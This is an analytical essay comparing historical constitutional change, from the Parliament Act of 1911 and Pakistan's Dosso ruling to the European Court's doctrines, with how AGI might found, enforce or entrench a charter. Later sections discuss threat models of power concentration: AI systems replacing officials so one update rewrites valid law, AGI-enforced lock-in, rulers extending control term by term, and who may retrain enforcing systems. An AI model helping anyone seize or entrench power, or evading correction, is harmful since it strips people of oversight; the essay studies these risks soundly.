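In October 1831 the House of Lords rejected a bill to extend the vote and redistribute seats in the Commons. The following May, after riots and a change of government that failed within days, the king agreed to create enough new lords to outvote the bill's opponents, and the Lords let it through. From then on, according to Dicey, the Lords accepted that they ought to pass any bill the nation deliberately wanted, but they still claimed the right to judge whether the nation wanted it. In 1893 they rejected self-government for Ireland, and at the next election the voters returned a majority against it. Dicey doubted that, since 1832, the Lords had delayed anything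 the voters really wanted by as much as two years.

The House of Lords was especially reluctant to alter or reject bills on taxes and spending, and very rarely did so. But in November 1909 it threw out a budget that taxed land and high incomes. No court could overrule it. The government called an election, stayed in office, and got its budget in April 1910. It then set out to remove the Lords' veto altogether. In November 1910 George V secretly promised to create several hundred new lords if the government won a second election, which it did. When the Lords learned of the promise, enough of them gave way, and on 10 August 1911 they passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. Since then they have been able to delay a bill on taxes or spending by only a month. The Act let them delay most other bills for about two years.

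Most historians would date the loss of the veto to 1911, when the law changed, but other dates are reasonable answers to slightly different questions. A historian who wants to know when the Lords stopped being able to defeat the voters could choose 1832, because the longest delay that Dicey thought the Lords had imposed on the voters since then was close to the two years in the Act. The Act made the most difference to bills like the Irish one, which the Commons supported and the voters perhaps did not. Such a bill became law without the Lords' consent in 1914, so that year is defensible too. A historian looking for the point of no return might choose November 1910, when the king made his promise, which only a handful of people knew about.

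### How control becomes law

The Parliament Act had an effect only because judges and officials treated it as law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why they do. A parking fine is valid because a local bylaw allows it, the bylaw is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because Parliament passed it. The chain ends in what Hart called the rule of recognition, the test that officials use to identify valid law. Nothing makes this rule valid, but it exists as long as officials use it and regard it as a standard that they and their colleagues ought to follow.

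The last condition separates law from control. A company that delays a new model because it fears the president is not following a law in Hart's sense. If judges, civil servants and the company's own lawyers came to regard any release without the president's approval as unlawful, the president's control would become part of the legal system, even if Congress had never voted on it.

The legal scholar William Wade had reached a similar view of Parliament in 1955. He argued that the judges' obedience to Acts of Parliament is an "ultimate political fact". Parliament cannot establish it by statute, because the statute would count only if judges already obeyed Parliament. Only the judges can change it, and Wade called such a change a revolution, even if it is peaceful. For example, English courts enforced laws that Parliament made without a king after Charles I was executed in 1649, then treated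 those laws as void after the monarchy returned in 1660.

Judges in Pakistan had to make this kind of choice within three weeks of a coup. On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza abolished the two-year-old constitution and declared martial law. The Supreme Court was due to decide the case of a man named Dosso, whom a council of elders had convicted of murder under a colonial regulation. A lower court had overturned the conviction because the procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality, which would no longer apply if the constitution was not in force.

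In *State v. Dosso*, decided on 27 October, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that a successful coup is a recognised way of changing a constitution. He relied on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who argued that every legal order rests on a basic norm, the assumption that people ought to obey its constitution. A successful revolution can replace this norm. Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm*, points out that because Kelsen separated law from morality, his theory involves no judgement of how the new rulers came to power. On the night of the decision, General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out.

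Twenty days was not long enough to show that the coup had succeeded, as Mirza's own fall made plain. Kelsen's theory was also meant to describe what lawyers assume once a new order is working, but Munir used it in a ruling that helped to make this one work. Courts in several other former colonies still drew on his reasoning over the next five decades, according to Raza in *On the Disruption of Post-colonial Constitutional Order*. Pakistan's Supreme Court rejected it in 1972 and called a later military ruler, Yahya Khan, a usurper, but he had already lost power by then. In 1977 the court accepted another coup on grounds of necessity.

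Hart wrote that when courts settle questions about the most fundamental rules, "all that succeeds is success". That describes the Pakistani judges well, but it also applies to courts that take power without military backing.

### Europe's constitution in all but name

In March 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Rome, which created a common market. Boerger-De Smedt (2012), in *Negotiating the Foundations of European Law, 1950–57*, finds that most of the governments deliberately avoided giving it a constitutional basis, but that a few politicians and lawyers managed to insert the potential for one.

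The governments that negotiated the treaty meant the new European Court of Justice to have little power over them. *Between Constraints and Innovation* (Rasmussen, 2023) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives. If a government broke the treaty, the European Commission or another government could take it to the Court, which could declare a breach but could not impose a penalty or strike down a national law. Private companies and citizens could not sue a government there.

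Article 177 gave them an indirect route. It allowed any national court hearing a case to ask the European Court how to interpret European law, and obliged courts of last instance to ask. The national court would then apply the answer itself. The lawyers who drafted the article removed wording that would have let the European Court rule on how European law applied inside a country, because they wanted to leave national constitutions intact.

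In 1962 a Dutch tax tribunal used Article 177 in a dispute over import duty on a chemical used in adhesives. The transport company Van Gend en Loos had imported the chemical from West Germany, and the Dutch authorities had charged 8% duty instead of 3%, although the treaty prohibited new increases. The next year the European Court of Justice ruled that such an increase was illegal even if it resulted from reclassifying the product. More importantly, it held that companies and citizens could rely on parts of the treaty directly in national courts. In 1964, in a case about an unpaid Italian electricity bill, it added that European law overrides national law, including statutes passed later. These doctrines, known as direct effect and supremacy, do not appear explicitly in the treaty. Rasmussen (2008) argues that direct effect and easy access through national courts turned the treaty from a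 list of states' obligations into a catalogue of rights for their citizens.

The arrangement then reinforced itself, because other litigants saw from each ruling what they might win. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000), in *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, report that the European Court had heard about 100 cases a year on average since its creation, compared with fewer than two at the International Court of Justice. National judges carried out the rulings, so a government that wanted to disobey had to defy its own courts. France's highest civil court accepted the supremacy of European law even though members of parliament threatened to reduce its powers. In 1990 British judges suspended part of an Act of Parliament that kept Spanish-owned boats out of British fishing quotas. Wade, who had said that only judges could change the basic rule about Parliament, concluded that they had now done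 so and that it was a revolution.

By the turn of the century the treaties had become what Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, call "a constitution in all but name". European leaders then tried to adopt a formal constitution. In December 2001 they set up the European Convention, an assembly of members from governments, national parliaments and European institutions. One critic, in a text published by the historical archive CVCE (2002), complained that it had "no legitimacy, no mandate and no responsibility". Opponents of the Philadelphia convention had made a similar complaint. The governments signed a version of the European Convention's draft in October 2004. If every member state had ratified it, the constitution would have passed all four tests for a founding.

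Spanish voters approved the proposed EU constitution, but in 2005 about 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected it. Two years later, the governments abandoned the single document called a constitution, along with its references to a flag and an anthem. They put much of the rest into the Lisbon Treaty, which amended the existing treaties and took effect in December 2009. It created a longer-serving president for the leaders' meetings, changed the voting rules, made the charter of rights legally binding, and set out a procedure for leaving the EU. Only Ireland held referendums on the treaty, and its voters rejected it in the first and approved it in the second.

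The constitution that French and Dutch voters rejected had also contained a clause stating that European law takes precedence over national law. The governments left the clause out of the Lisbon Treaty and instead attached a declaration recalling the Court's case law. Neither the votes nor the omission had much practical effect on the rule, because national courts had already been applying it for years.

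The European case does not show that drift generally succeeds where foundings fail. French and Dutch voters could reject the proposed constitution with little risk because the existing treaties stayed in force. Voters choosing between a new constitution and collapse would face a different decision.

### Which choice made the difference

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the critical choice in the history of Europe's constitution came when the negotiators put Article 177 into the treaty, before the rulings of 1963 and 1964 where the usual history starts. They look for a critical juncture, a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. They judge candidates by how much each raised the outcome's probability and how long its effects lasted relative to the length of the period.

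Capoccia and Kelemen point out that the negotiators could easily have left out Article 177, quoting Keohane and colleagues, who call it "an incidental provision suggested by a low-level German customs official". Once in the treaty, the article gave the Court a steady flow of cases, and judges and litigants each had their own reasons to keep using it. Capoccia and Kelemen consider the 1963 and 1964 rulings necessary but less critical. National courts and governments accepted the new doctrines gradually, and the process was complete only in 1979, so the supposed turning point lasted sixteen years. The Court also had a constant interest in expanding European law and plenty of cases in which to do it, so if it had not announced the doctrines when it did, it might well have done so later.

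The story about the customs official is probably wrong, and Keohane and colleagues give no source for it. Rasmussen found that Nicola Catalano, an Italian government lawyer, proposed the procedure in mid-December 1956. His main model was Italy's new constitutional court, which had held its first hearing that April. Pescatore, who represented Luxembourg in the drafting group, also recalled in *Les travaux du « groupe juridique » dans la négociation des traités de Rome* (1981) that the idea was Catalano's, and suspected that not everyone had realised how important it was. The heads of the national delegations approved it in January 1957, apparently with little discussion.

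Catalano's role supports the claim that governments overlooked the article, but it also makes the article look less accidental. The 1951 treaty on coal and steel already had a similar procedure for questions about whether European decisions were valid. The Germans knew a similar procedure from their own constitutional court, and Pescatore recalled that the principle met no resistance, so some version of Article 177 was fairly likely. The drafters disagreed more about which courts could use it. Catalano wanted only courts of last instance to refer questions, because he thought lower courts were flooding the Italian system with poor ones. According to him, his colleagues refused because they feared that reaching the European Court would cost private litigants too much. Van Gend en Loos could probably have reached the European Court even under his version, since the Dutch tribunal had the final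 say in tax cases. But lower courts, which became some of the European Court's most useful allies, would have had no direct access to it.

The article's effects did not surprise everyone. Catalano, who understood the provision better than the ministers who signed it, explained in a 1957 book that citizens could now bring their own government's conduct before the European Court by starting a case at home and raising a question of European law.

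The rival view is that no single choice was decisive. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that most research describes a gradual process, and they list other steps that mattered, including the introduction of majority voting, the steady rise in referrals, and the occasions when powerful governments chose not to confront the Court. Rasmussen's *Revolutionizing European law* (2014) concludes that the 1963 ruling had its full effect only after the Single European Act of 1986, a treaty revision that pushed reluctant governments and courts to accept the legal order the Court had built. Until 1989, France's highest administrative court still ranked French statutes passed after the treaty above the treaty itself, ten years after Capoccia and Kelemen consider the matter settled.

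The same few people also kept pushing in the same direction. Catalano became a judge on the European Court in 1958. By 1959 he had changed his mind about referrals and was telling Dutch officials that national courts should send as many as possible. Michel Gaudet, another of the drafters, later ran the Commission's Legal Service, and Rasmussen's *Establishing a constitutional practice of European law* (2012) traces the core argument of the 1963 ruling to that office. If the Court had ruled the other way, these lawyers would presumably have tried again.

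Governments argued against the Court in its major cases of the 1960s, but they never amended the treaty to stop it, which would have required all of them to agree. Some political scientists infer that they did not much mind, because each wanted a court that would hold the others to their promises. If so, the change was less of a defeat for the governments than it looks, though they had still not asked their voters about it.

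The change in Europe's constitutional order began in 1957 with Article 177, a clause with a known author and an exact date. Capoccia and Kelemen make a good case that it was the most important single step. But authority had hardly moved by then, and at most a few lawyers could have said where it was going. The shift took about thirty years and reached different courts at different times, so by the test of bounded time it was drift.

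### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The House of Lords lost its veto gradually, over eighty years, which gave people time to object and sometimes to recover what they had lost. France's administrative judges resisted the supremacy of European law for fourteen years after the civil judges had accepted it. Britain left the European Union in 2020, using the exit procedure that the Lisbon Treaty had taken from the failed European constitution, and Parliament later abolished the supremacy of European law in Britain by statute. If AI brought about a comparable change in three years, it might be complete before opponents could bring their first court case.

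Each of these changes also required many people to do their jobs differently. Ayub Khan needed clerks and soldiers as well as judges, and the European Court depended on thousands of national judges whom it could not command. Hart's rule of recognition consists of what such officials do. If AI systems took over most of their work, as in gradual disempowerment, whoever controlled the systems could use one software update to change what every office treated as valid law. There might be no officials left to resist the change, as the French administrative judges did.

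AI could also make a constitutional order much harder to change. The Lords gave way in 1911 to avoid the creation of hundreds of new peers, but that kind of pressure would not work on a system trained to apply one text and refuse all others. It is unclear whether software can regard a rule as a standard that it ought to follow, as Hart required of officials. If it cannot, a state run almost entirely by AI might be orderly and predictable without having law in Hart's sense.

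## Whether a written charter would last, and whether it should

A founding has little lasting effect unless people keep following its charter. Most national constitutions have not lasted even a generation. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the constitutional history of every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792 constitutional systems, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

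They estimated lifespans with event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study survival. It counts a constitution still in force at 40 as having lasted at least 40 years, which keeps existing constitutions in the sample without treating them as ended. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half of all constitutions were expected to have ended by age 18, and only 19% to reach 50. The risk of replacement peaked at about 10 years and again at about 35. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the median lifespan is 19 years.

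The average lifespan of constitutions varies widely by region. It was 32 years in Western Europe but only about ten in Africa. Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, calculated in 2025 that constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada had lasted 43 years on average, counting those still in force at their present age. A charter written by rich and stable countries might therefore last longer than the world average. But delegates would be writing a charter for AI during an upheaval, when constitutions tend to end.

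### Why constitutions die

Elkins and colleagues trace most of these deaths to leaders who want to do something the constitution forbids. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. A leader in this position has to consider whether anyone would punish him and whether he could get what he wants legally. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina who wanted second terms had their constitutions amended, and the constitutions survived.

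A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to amend. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as surviving whenever reformers follow its amendment procedure, however much they change. South Korea has rewritten its constitution several times in this way. But a year's amendments usually change little. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions correlated at 0.98 with the previous version, while replacements correlated at only 0.53 with the constitutions they replaced.

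A written constitution and the constitutional order under it also need not end together. Dominicans wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 and lived under authoritarian governments for most of that time. General Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile ended in 1990, but the country still has the constitution he introduced in 1980, heavily amended.

### Whether the words change anything

Even a charter that survives may not guide events. Strauss (2001) argues in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* that the American constitutional order would look much the same if it had no formal amendment process. In one of his examples, the Supreme Court struck down federal child labour laws in 1918 and 1922. Congress responded in 1924 by proposing an amendment that would have allowed such laws, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed a new law anyway in 1938, and the Court upheld it three years later,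 so the amendment's supporters got what they wanted without it.

Denning and Vile (2002), in *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments*, accept that amendments are often neither necessary nor sufficient for constitutional change, but deny that this makes them irrelevant. An essay at Law & Liberty blames the courts for constitutional change without amendments. It argues that people propose fewer amendments because judges revise the Constitution for them, just as people would write fewer contracts if judges routinely ignored the terms. In 1937 the Democrats had 75 senators to their opponents' 16, and they controlled both houses of the legislature in 34 of the 48 states, two short of the 36 needed to ratify an amendment. The Democrats could probably have written the New Deal into the Constitution if the Court had not made that unnecessary.

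If the essay is right, Strauss's argument would not apply to a charter that AGI enforced to the letter, since formal amendment might be the only way to change the rules. Strauss also makes an exception for the first few decades of the republic, so his argument does little to weaken the case for the importance of a founding text while it is new.

Some written rights seem to change how governments behave. Chilton and Versteeg report in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* that countries with constitutional rights to unionise, form political parties and practise a religion tend to respect those freedoms more. They found no such association for free speech, freedom of movement, education, healthcare or the ban on torture. Linos explains in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis* that they compared countries with and without a right, and countries before and after they adopted it.

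Their explanation is that a government will ignore a right unless it faces consequences for violating it. Citizens can impose those consequences only if they agree that the government has violated the right and each trusts that others will act too. A union or a church can organise this, and it has a strong motive to do so when its own existence is under threat. The victims of torture rarely have an organisation of their own. Even the stronger rights only slow governments down, and Chilton and Versteeg compare them to speed bumps. Linos doubts that vague wording can help citizens agree on who is in the wrong. If a rule told drivers to keep to whichever side was safer, they could still disagree about who had broken it.

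AGI could weaken even the rights that now work best, such as the right to strike, because a strike puts little pressure on employers once machines do the work. A charter that protected unions but not their bargaining power might leave them with a right that nobody had reason to respect.

### How AGI could enforce a charter

AGI could also enforce a charter itself. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could make a constitution last indefinitely. Suppose an alliance's charter forbids anyone to build an armed drone fleet without a vote of the member countries. Developers would first train an AGI to understand the charter and aim to enforce it. The members would then give the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the government directly, or the members might design every police and military robot to obey the charter and refer disputes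 to the AGI. These machines would also look for anyone trying to build robots that would not obey the charter.

Next, the members would store copies of the trained system in many places. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that digital error correction could keep the copies exact for millions of years, and that no local accident could destroy them all.

The working system would still have to learn about a changing world, and its goals might shift as it learned. Suppose after fifty years it approves a fleet of delivery drones that can also carry weapons. The members could load the original AGI from storage, tell it only what it needs to know about the drones, and ask whether the charter allows them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

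*AGI and Lock-in* suggests restarting several of the original AI systems, briefing each one differently, and having them debate the answer. A majority vote could also remove random errors. If eleven systems each had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would be wrong only about once in 3,400 decisions. But a vote would offer little protection if the same misleading evidence had persuaded them all.

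Such a system would remove the usual reasons constitutions fail. A president who wanted to stay past the end of a term could declare the charter void, as Vargas did, but an army of machines would still obey it. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. That claim is about feasibility and leaves open whether anyone would want to build one.

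Two countries that did not trust each other could use the same method for a treaty. Each would design all its military and police AI to uphold the treaty, and each would need a way to check that the other had done so. MacAskill thinks such checks would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its model weights. Both sides could then avoid fighting, or constantly preparing to fight.

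### Where enforcement could fail

All of this depends on alignment, which *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges nobody has solved. The paper argues for optimism because developers could test an AI in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts, which they cannot do with a human official. But a system might pass every test and still have learned a slightly wrong version of the charter. Members who consulted the stored original would then get the same wrong answer each time.

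Verifying the treaty is harder than reading one set of weights, because an inspector might prove that every robot she is shown upholds it without proving that the other country has no others hidden. The treaty could therefore depend on ordinary inspections of factories and data centres, at least until it had enough machines of its own to search for hidden ones.

Faithful recreations of a charter's drafters could still disagree about what it means. In 1791 Madison argued in Congress that the Constitution did not allow a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. As president in 1816, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank, having accepted that years of practice had settled the question. Anyone who consulted recreations of the two men would have to choose between them, and also between Madison's views in 1791 and in 1816. Delegates often agree on a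 text because its vague clauses let each side expect to win later. Training an AGI to apply those clauses would settle some of these disputes early, perhaps without the delegates noticing, and would give the trainers a share in writing the charter.

The power to amend the charter could matter more than anything in the original text. If nobody had that power, errors would be permanent, and if a small board had it, the board would rule. If every citizen had a vote, a country could outvote the others by creating more citizens, since AGI could make populations grow rapidly, especially those of digital people. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar therefore propose fixed voting shares for the member countries, weighted so that small countries do not get disproportionate power. They acknowledge that the shares could become very unfair as populations changed, and somebody would then need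 the authority to revise them.

Andy Hall, a political economist, argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that constitutions restrain the powerful only by making them worse off if they abuse their power. After England's revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove the king, so a king who broke his promises to lenders risked both his income and his throne. Frederick the Great of Prussia was a tolerant ruler who abolished torture, but nothing bound his successors to his values.

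Hall puts the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude in the second category. The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and could retrain Claude to follow a different one. Hall calls this arrangement "enlightened absolutism, written down". As a first step, he suggests an outside board of five to seven members that could delay a model's release by 90 days.

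An AGI that enforces a charter could prevent, rather than just deter, abuse by a president who has no access to its training. Hall's argument would still apply to people who can retrain the AGI, because the charter would be protected from them only if unauthorised retraining were difficult or deterred. Several rival governments might each hold part of the authorisation needed to change the system and keep a copy of the original for comparison. This would bring back Hall's divided power, along with the risk of deadlock. Making retraining impossible for everyone would remove the danger of abuse, but it would also make any mistake in the first training permanent.

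### Charters with an expiry date

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because he calculated that most of the adults who adopted it would be dead by then. His figure is close to how long constitutions actually last. But Elkins and colleagues think longer lives are usually better for democracy. Parties, central banks and habits of cooperation need time to develop under a constitution, and citizens learn with time what it requires of their leaders. Frequent rewriting also gives ambitious politicians more chances to tilt the rules. France is one of the few countries to have remained a stable democracy while periodically replacing its constitution.

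The argument for expiry is stronger when the drafters know very little about the world they are writing for. MacAskill and Hadshar propose an interim arrangement for an AGI project, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years. They expect people to design a better world government with more time to think and AGI to help them.

One proposed model is Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The American member began with 61% of the votes. The interim agreements called for a permanent settlement by 1970, but negotiations were long and it took effect in 1973. It capped each member at 40% of the votes. So a dominant country did give up control, both on paper and in practice, though three years late. But the United States needed partners to provide ground stations at the other end of its satellite links, while a country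 with superintelligence might not need partners at all.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes much shorter terms. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach one of the best possible outcomes, whatever that turns out to be. Once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country would invite every other country to a convention with one month to write a constitution. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. They could keep renewing it until they had settled their remaining questions, which might take a few months or thousands of years. A month is much easier to ask for than a century, and the delegates would decide on each extension with better information and AI advice than before.

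### Lock-in escape velocity

A dictator could use the same process of extension. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", rulers use ten secure years to gain another twenty, and then another forty. They don't need to plan for permanent rule at the start. They might begin by protecting only their hold on office, and later protect particular laws and values too.

If the first term lasted ten years and each later term was twice as long as the one before, ten terms would last 10,230 years. The leaders' chance of ruling that long depends on their risk of losing power in each term. At a constant 10% per term, they would have a 35% chance of completing all ten, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. Permanent rule requires the risk to keep falling quickly. If it began at 10% and halved with every term, for example, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

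Jacob Watts raised two objections in a comment on MacAskill's post. The first was that rulers who entrench themselves want power throughout, and each success helps them get more of it, but delegates may change their minds as they deliberate, so it is less clear why one period of reflection should lead to a longer one. The second was that a world that adopts a constitution for a month, then a year, then longer still is sliding gradually into lock-in.

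The second objection has precedents. West Germany's 1949 constitution was called the Basic Law because it was meant to be provisional until the country reunited. When that happened in 1990, East Germany joined under the existing text, which is still in force. South Africa did replace its 1993 interim constitution, but the final text had to follow 34 principles set out in the interim one. The Constitutional Court sent the first draft back in 1996 because it did not comply with all of them. Most people regard both outcomes as successes, and in both countries the temporary text shaped the permanent order.

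Whether renewal turns into lock-in may depend on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose the one-year constitution puts the leading country in command of all military AI. If the constitution stays in force until the delegates adopt a replacement, that country can keep command by blocking every proposal. If command returns to the separate governments when the constitution expires, the leading country has to win their consent again. But the expiry date is an effective check only if those governments can still run their own forces after a year without practice, and if the AI systems obey it.

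### Choosing between a founding and drift

Edmund Burke made the classic case for gradual change in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that no single generation was wise enough to design a society from first principles, and that old institutions deserved respect because many generations had used them and corrected their faults. But he also warned that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself. The constitutions that lasted because people could amend them support this warning.

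His argument supports drift less strongly under AI. It relies on long experience and on people who can see and correct an institution's faults. If a supplier's default settings came to govern hospitals, courts and police within three years, no generation would have tested them. Many countries might adopt the same settings at once, leaving no other arrangement to compare them with. People can correct drift only while they notice what is changing and can still do without the new system.

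A founding allows debate beforehand and shows voters which delegates supported a clause. In *On Revolution* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt admired the American founders for creating a new political order by deliberating together and binding themselves with mutual promises. She thought that governing their own towns and colonies had prepared them to do this, and that the Constitution's authority came from the act of founding itself. Elkins and colleagues provide some evidence that participation matters, since public ratification was associated with longer-lived constitutions in democracies, though not in dictatorships.

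A month-long convention in which one country made the decisions would be a poor founding by Arendt's standard, because most of the people it bound would have promised nothing. Machine enforcement is also a problem, because people keep a promise by choosing to. Citizens who could not break their charter would have little occasion to decide whether it still deserved their support.

Loose enforcement of a charter lets governments ignore good clauses, but it also lets citizens resist terrible ones. The US Constitution of 1787 forbade any amendment banning the slave trade before 1808, and it required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Many northerners refused to help return them. Shadrach Minkins had escaped from slavery in Virginia, and in 1851 a crowd freed him from a federal courtroom in Boston. Juries failed to convict anyone for the rescue. An AGI that enforced the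 text of 1787 would have sent Minkins back.

For a society that knows as little about its future as ours does, a public founding with a modest text looks better than either a permanent charter or drift. Delegates could set short terms, return powers to their previous holders when a term ended, and leave questions such as the ownership of distant stars to later conventions. If they were unsure about a clause, they could keep human officials involved in enforcing it, so that someone could still refuse. But they could not put off deciding who may retrain the machines that enforce the charter, because whoever had that power during the first term could decide whether a second term took place.

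## How to measure how decisive a period is

If a society keeps renewing a temporary charter, or drifts for decades without one, some periods will settle more than others. These periods are hard to compare because their lengths differ so much. The twenty years before a month-long convention may change more in total than the convention does, while the convention changes more per day. Political scientists have proposed a score for comparing such periods. A second measure comes from the mathematics of forecasting, and it can rank them differently.

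### Junctures, tipping points and near misses

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a short period in which choices matter more than they do before or after it. The period must be short relative to the process it sets off, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. Whether a period is critical also depends on the institution. The crisis of 1909–11 was critical for the House of Lords but not for the right to vote, which Parliament extended in 1918.

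At a tipping point, by contrast, pressure that has built up for years passes a threshold, and the outcome then changes quickly. At the central bank that follows an AI system's advice for twenty years, economists retire one by one until, one Friday, the last person who could set interest rates without the system leaves. The bank loses its independence that day. Its governors might have delayed this by paying her to stay, but they could have hired and trained other people in any of the previous twenty years. Because the loss became steadily more likely over those years, Capoccia and Kelemen would not call that Friday a critical juncture.

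It can be hard to tell whether a change came from built-up pressure or from the decisions of a few people. Some scholars argue that pressure for Britain's Reform Act of 1832 had built up continuously, which would make its passage a tipping point. In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia describes Thomas Ertman's opposing account. People had demanded reform since the mid-eighteenth century, but the demand rose in hard times and fell during prosperity or national emergencies. Ertman attributes the reform to decisions that a few politicians, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, made between 1827 and 1835.

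A juncture need not lead to change. In early 1932, armed supporters of Finland's far-right Lapua Movement gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded that the government resign. President Svinhufvud told them over the radio to go home, most of them did, and Finland remained a democracy. Capoccia and Kelemen insist that near misses like this count as junctures. If historians studied only the crises in which democracies fell, they could not tell which decisions had affected the outcome.

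Collier and Munck (2022), in the *Introduction* to a volume on critical junctures, instead defend the older view that a juncture is a large, rapid and discontinuous change, which would exclude Finland's escape. They also prefer to leave open how free the people involved were, because earlier conditions often limit what leaders can do in a crisis. The wider definition works better for dating when a constitutional order was decided, because a government that nearly gives one general command of all its military AI, and then refuses, may have settled as much as one that agrees.

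### The criticalness score

Two historians may each make a good case that a different period was critical for the same outcome. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

criticalness = ((P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂)) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the period, and P₂ is its probability just after the period. T₁ is the length of the period, and T₂ is the time from the period's end to the outcome.

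The first part measures the jump in probability. Dividing by 1 − ln P₂ gives more weight to a jump that leaves the outcome nearly certain. A rise from 0 to 0.5 counts as about 0.3, while a rise from 0.5 to 1 counts as 0.5. The second part measures how long the effect lasts compared with the period itself. The logarithm keeps events from scoring highest merely because they happened long ago.

P₁ has to be the lowest probability reached during the period so that the measure counts near misses. Suppose the chance that an elected government keeps control of its army's AI falls from 0.9 to 0.3 during a crisis and then recovers to 0.9. Comparing the probabilities before and after the crisis would show no change, but the rise from the lowest point is 0.6.

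Capoccia and Kelemen call the score a "heuristic device" that makes explicit what people already argue about, as in their own argument for ranking Article 177 above the later European rulings. They do not expect historians to calculate it, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to past events. The score also explains why a decision made years beforehand, which raised an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, could be more critical than one made in the final hours, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95.

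Even as a heuristic, the score is ambiguous because it is unclear what T₂ measures. Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. The historian Henry Turner found that a full return to democracy was no longer possible by then but a military government was, and that the choice lay with about a dozen people. Capoccia and Kelemen say the month had great leverage because the regime that followed lasted twelve years. But they define T₂ as the time until the outcome, which they describe here as a fully consolidated Nazi regime. Hitler had arguably achieved that by August 1934, when he took over the president's powers. The logarithm is about 5.0 if T₂ is twelve years and 2.9 if it is eighteen months, so using twelve years makes the score about 70% higher.

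To see how the score treats foundings and drift, suppose the outcome is a single alliance commanding most of the world's military AI thirty years after the period ends. A convention might raise the probability of this outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 in a month, or drift might raise it by the same amount over twenty years. In a third case, drift raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.55, then governments sign a charter confirming the arrangement at a month-long ceremony, which raises it to 0.6.

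| Period | Length | Rise in probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 1 month | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.95 |
| Drift with the same effect | 20 years | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Drift before the ceremony | 20 years | 0.1 to 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Ceremony | 1 month | 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.19 |

The convention scores about fifteen times as high as drift with the same effect. That is defensible if the question is when choices mattered most per day. But the drift before the ceremony produced nine-tenths of the effect, and the ceremony still outscores it, so a short event can score well even if it changed little.

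The ceremony's lead depends on when the outcome occurs. If the outcome occurs fifty years later instead of thirty, the drift scores 0.26 and the ceremony 0.21. Even then, the ceremony's score is about four-fifths of the drift's, though its effect is only a ninth as large.

The score also depends on how one divides the period. If the probability rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.6 over twenty years, the 240 months scored separately add up to about 1.5, compared with 0.13 for the period as a whole. A drift that took forty years would get a negative score, because it would last longer than the thirty years that followed it. Capoccia and Kelemen do not count a period with a negative score as a critical juncture.

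They could reasonably reply that they designed the score to compare short periods. They say a different model may suit long ones better, and Capoccia later accepted that the idea of a critical juncture does not apply where people revise an institution continuously. But using the score to compare a founding with drift partly decides the answer in advance.

### The share of uncertainty resolved

A second measure is how much of the uncertainty about an outcome a period can be expected to resolve. Suppose a well-informed observer gives a yes-or-no outcome probability p. A common measure of her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and zero once she knows the outcome.

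A rational observer expects her forecast to stay the same on average. If she expected it to be higher tomorrow, she ought to raise it today. So if her forecast moves from p to some new value q, the average of q over everything she might learn is p. The average squared change, (q − p)², therefore equals the average of q² minus p². This is also the average fall in her uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q). The expected squared changes over all periods until the outcome is known must therefore add up to p(1 − p), the uncertainty she started with. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this result to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. The result also lets us divide the initial uncertainty among periods of any length.

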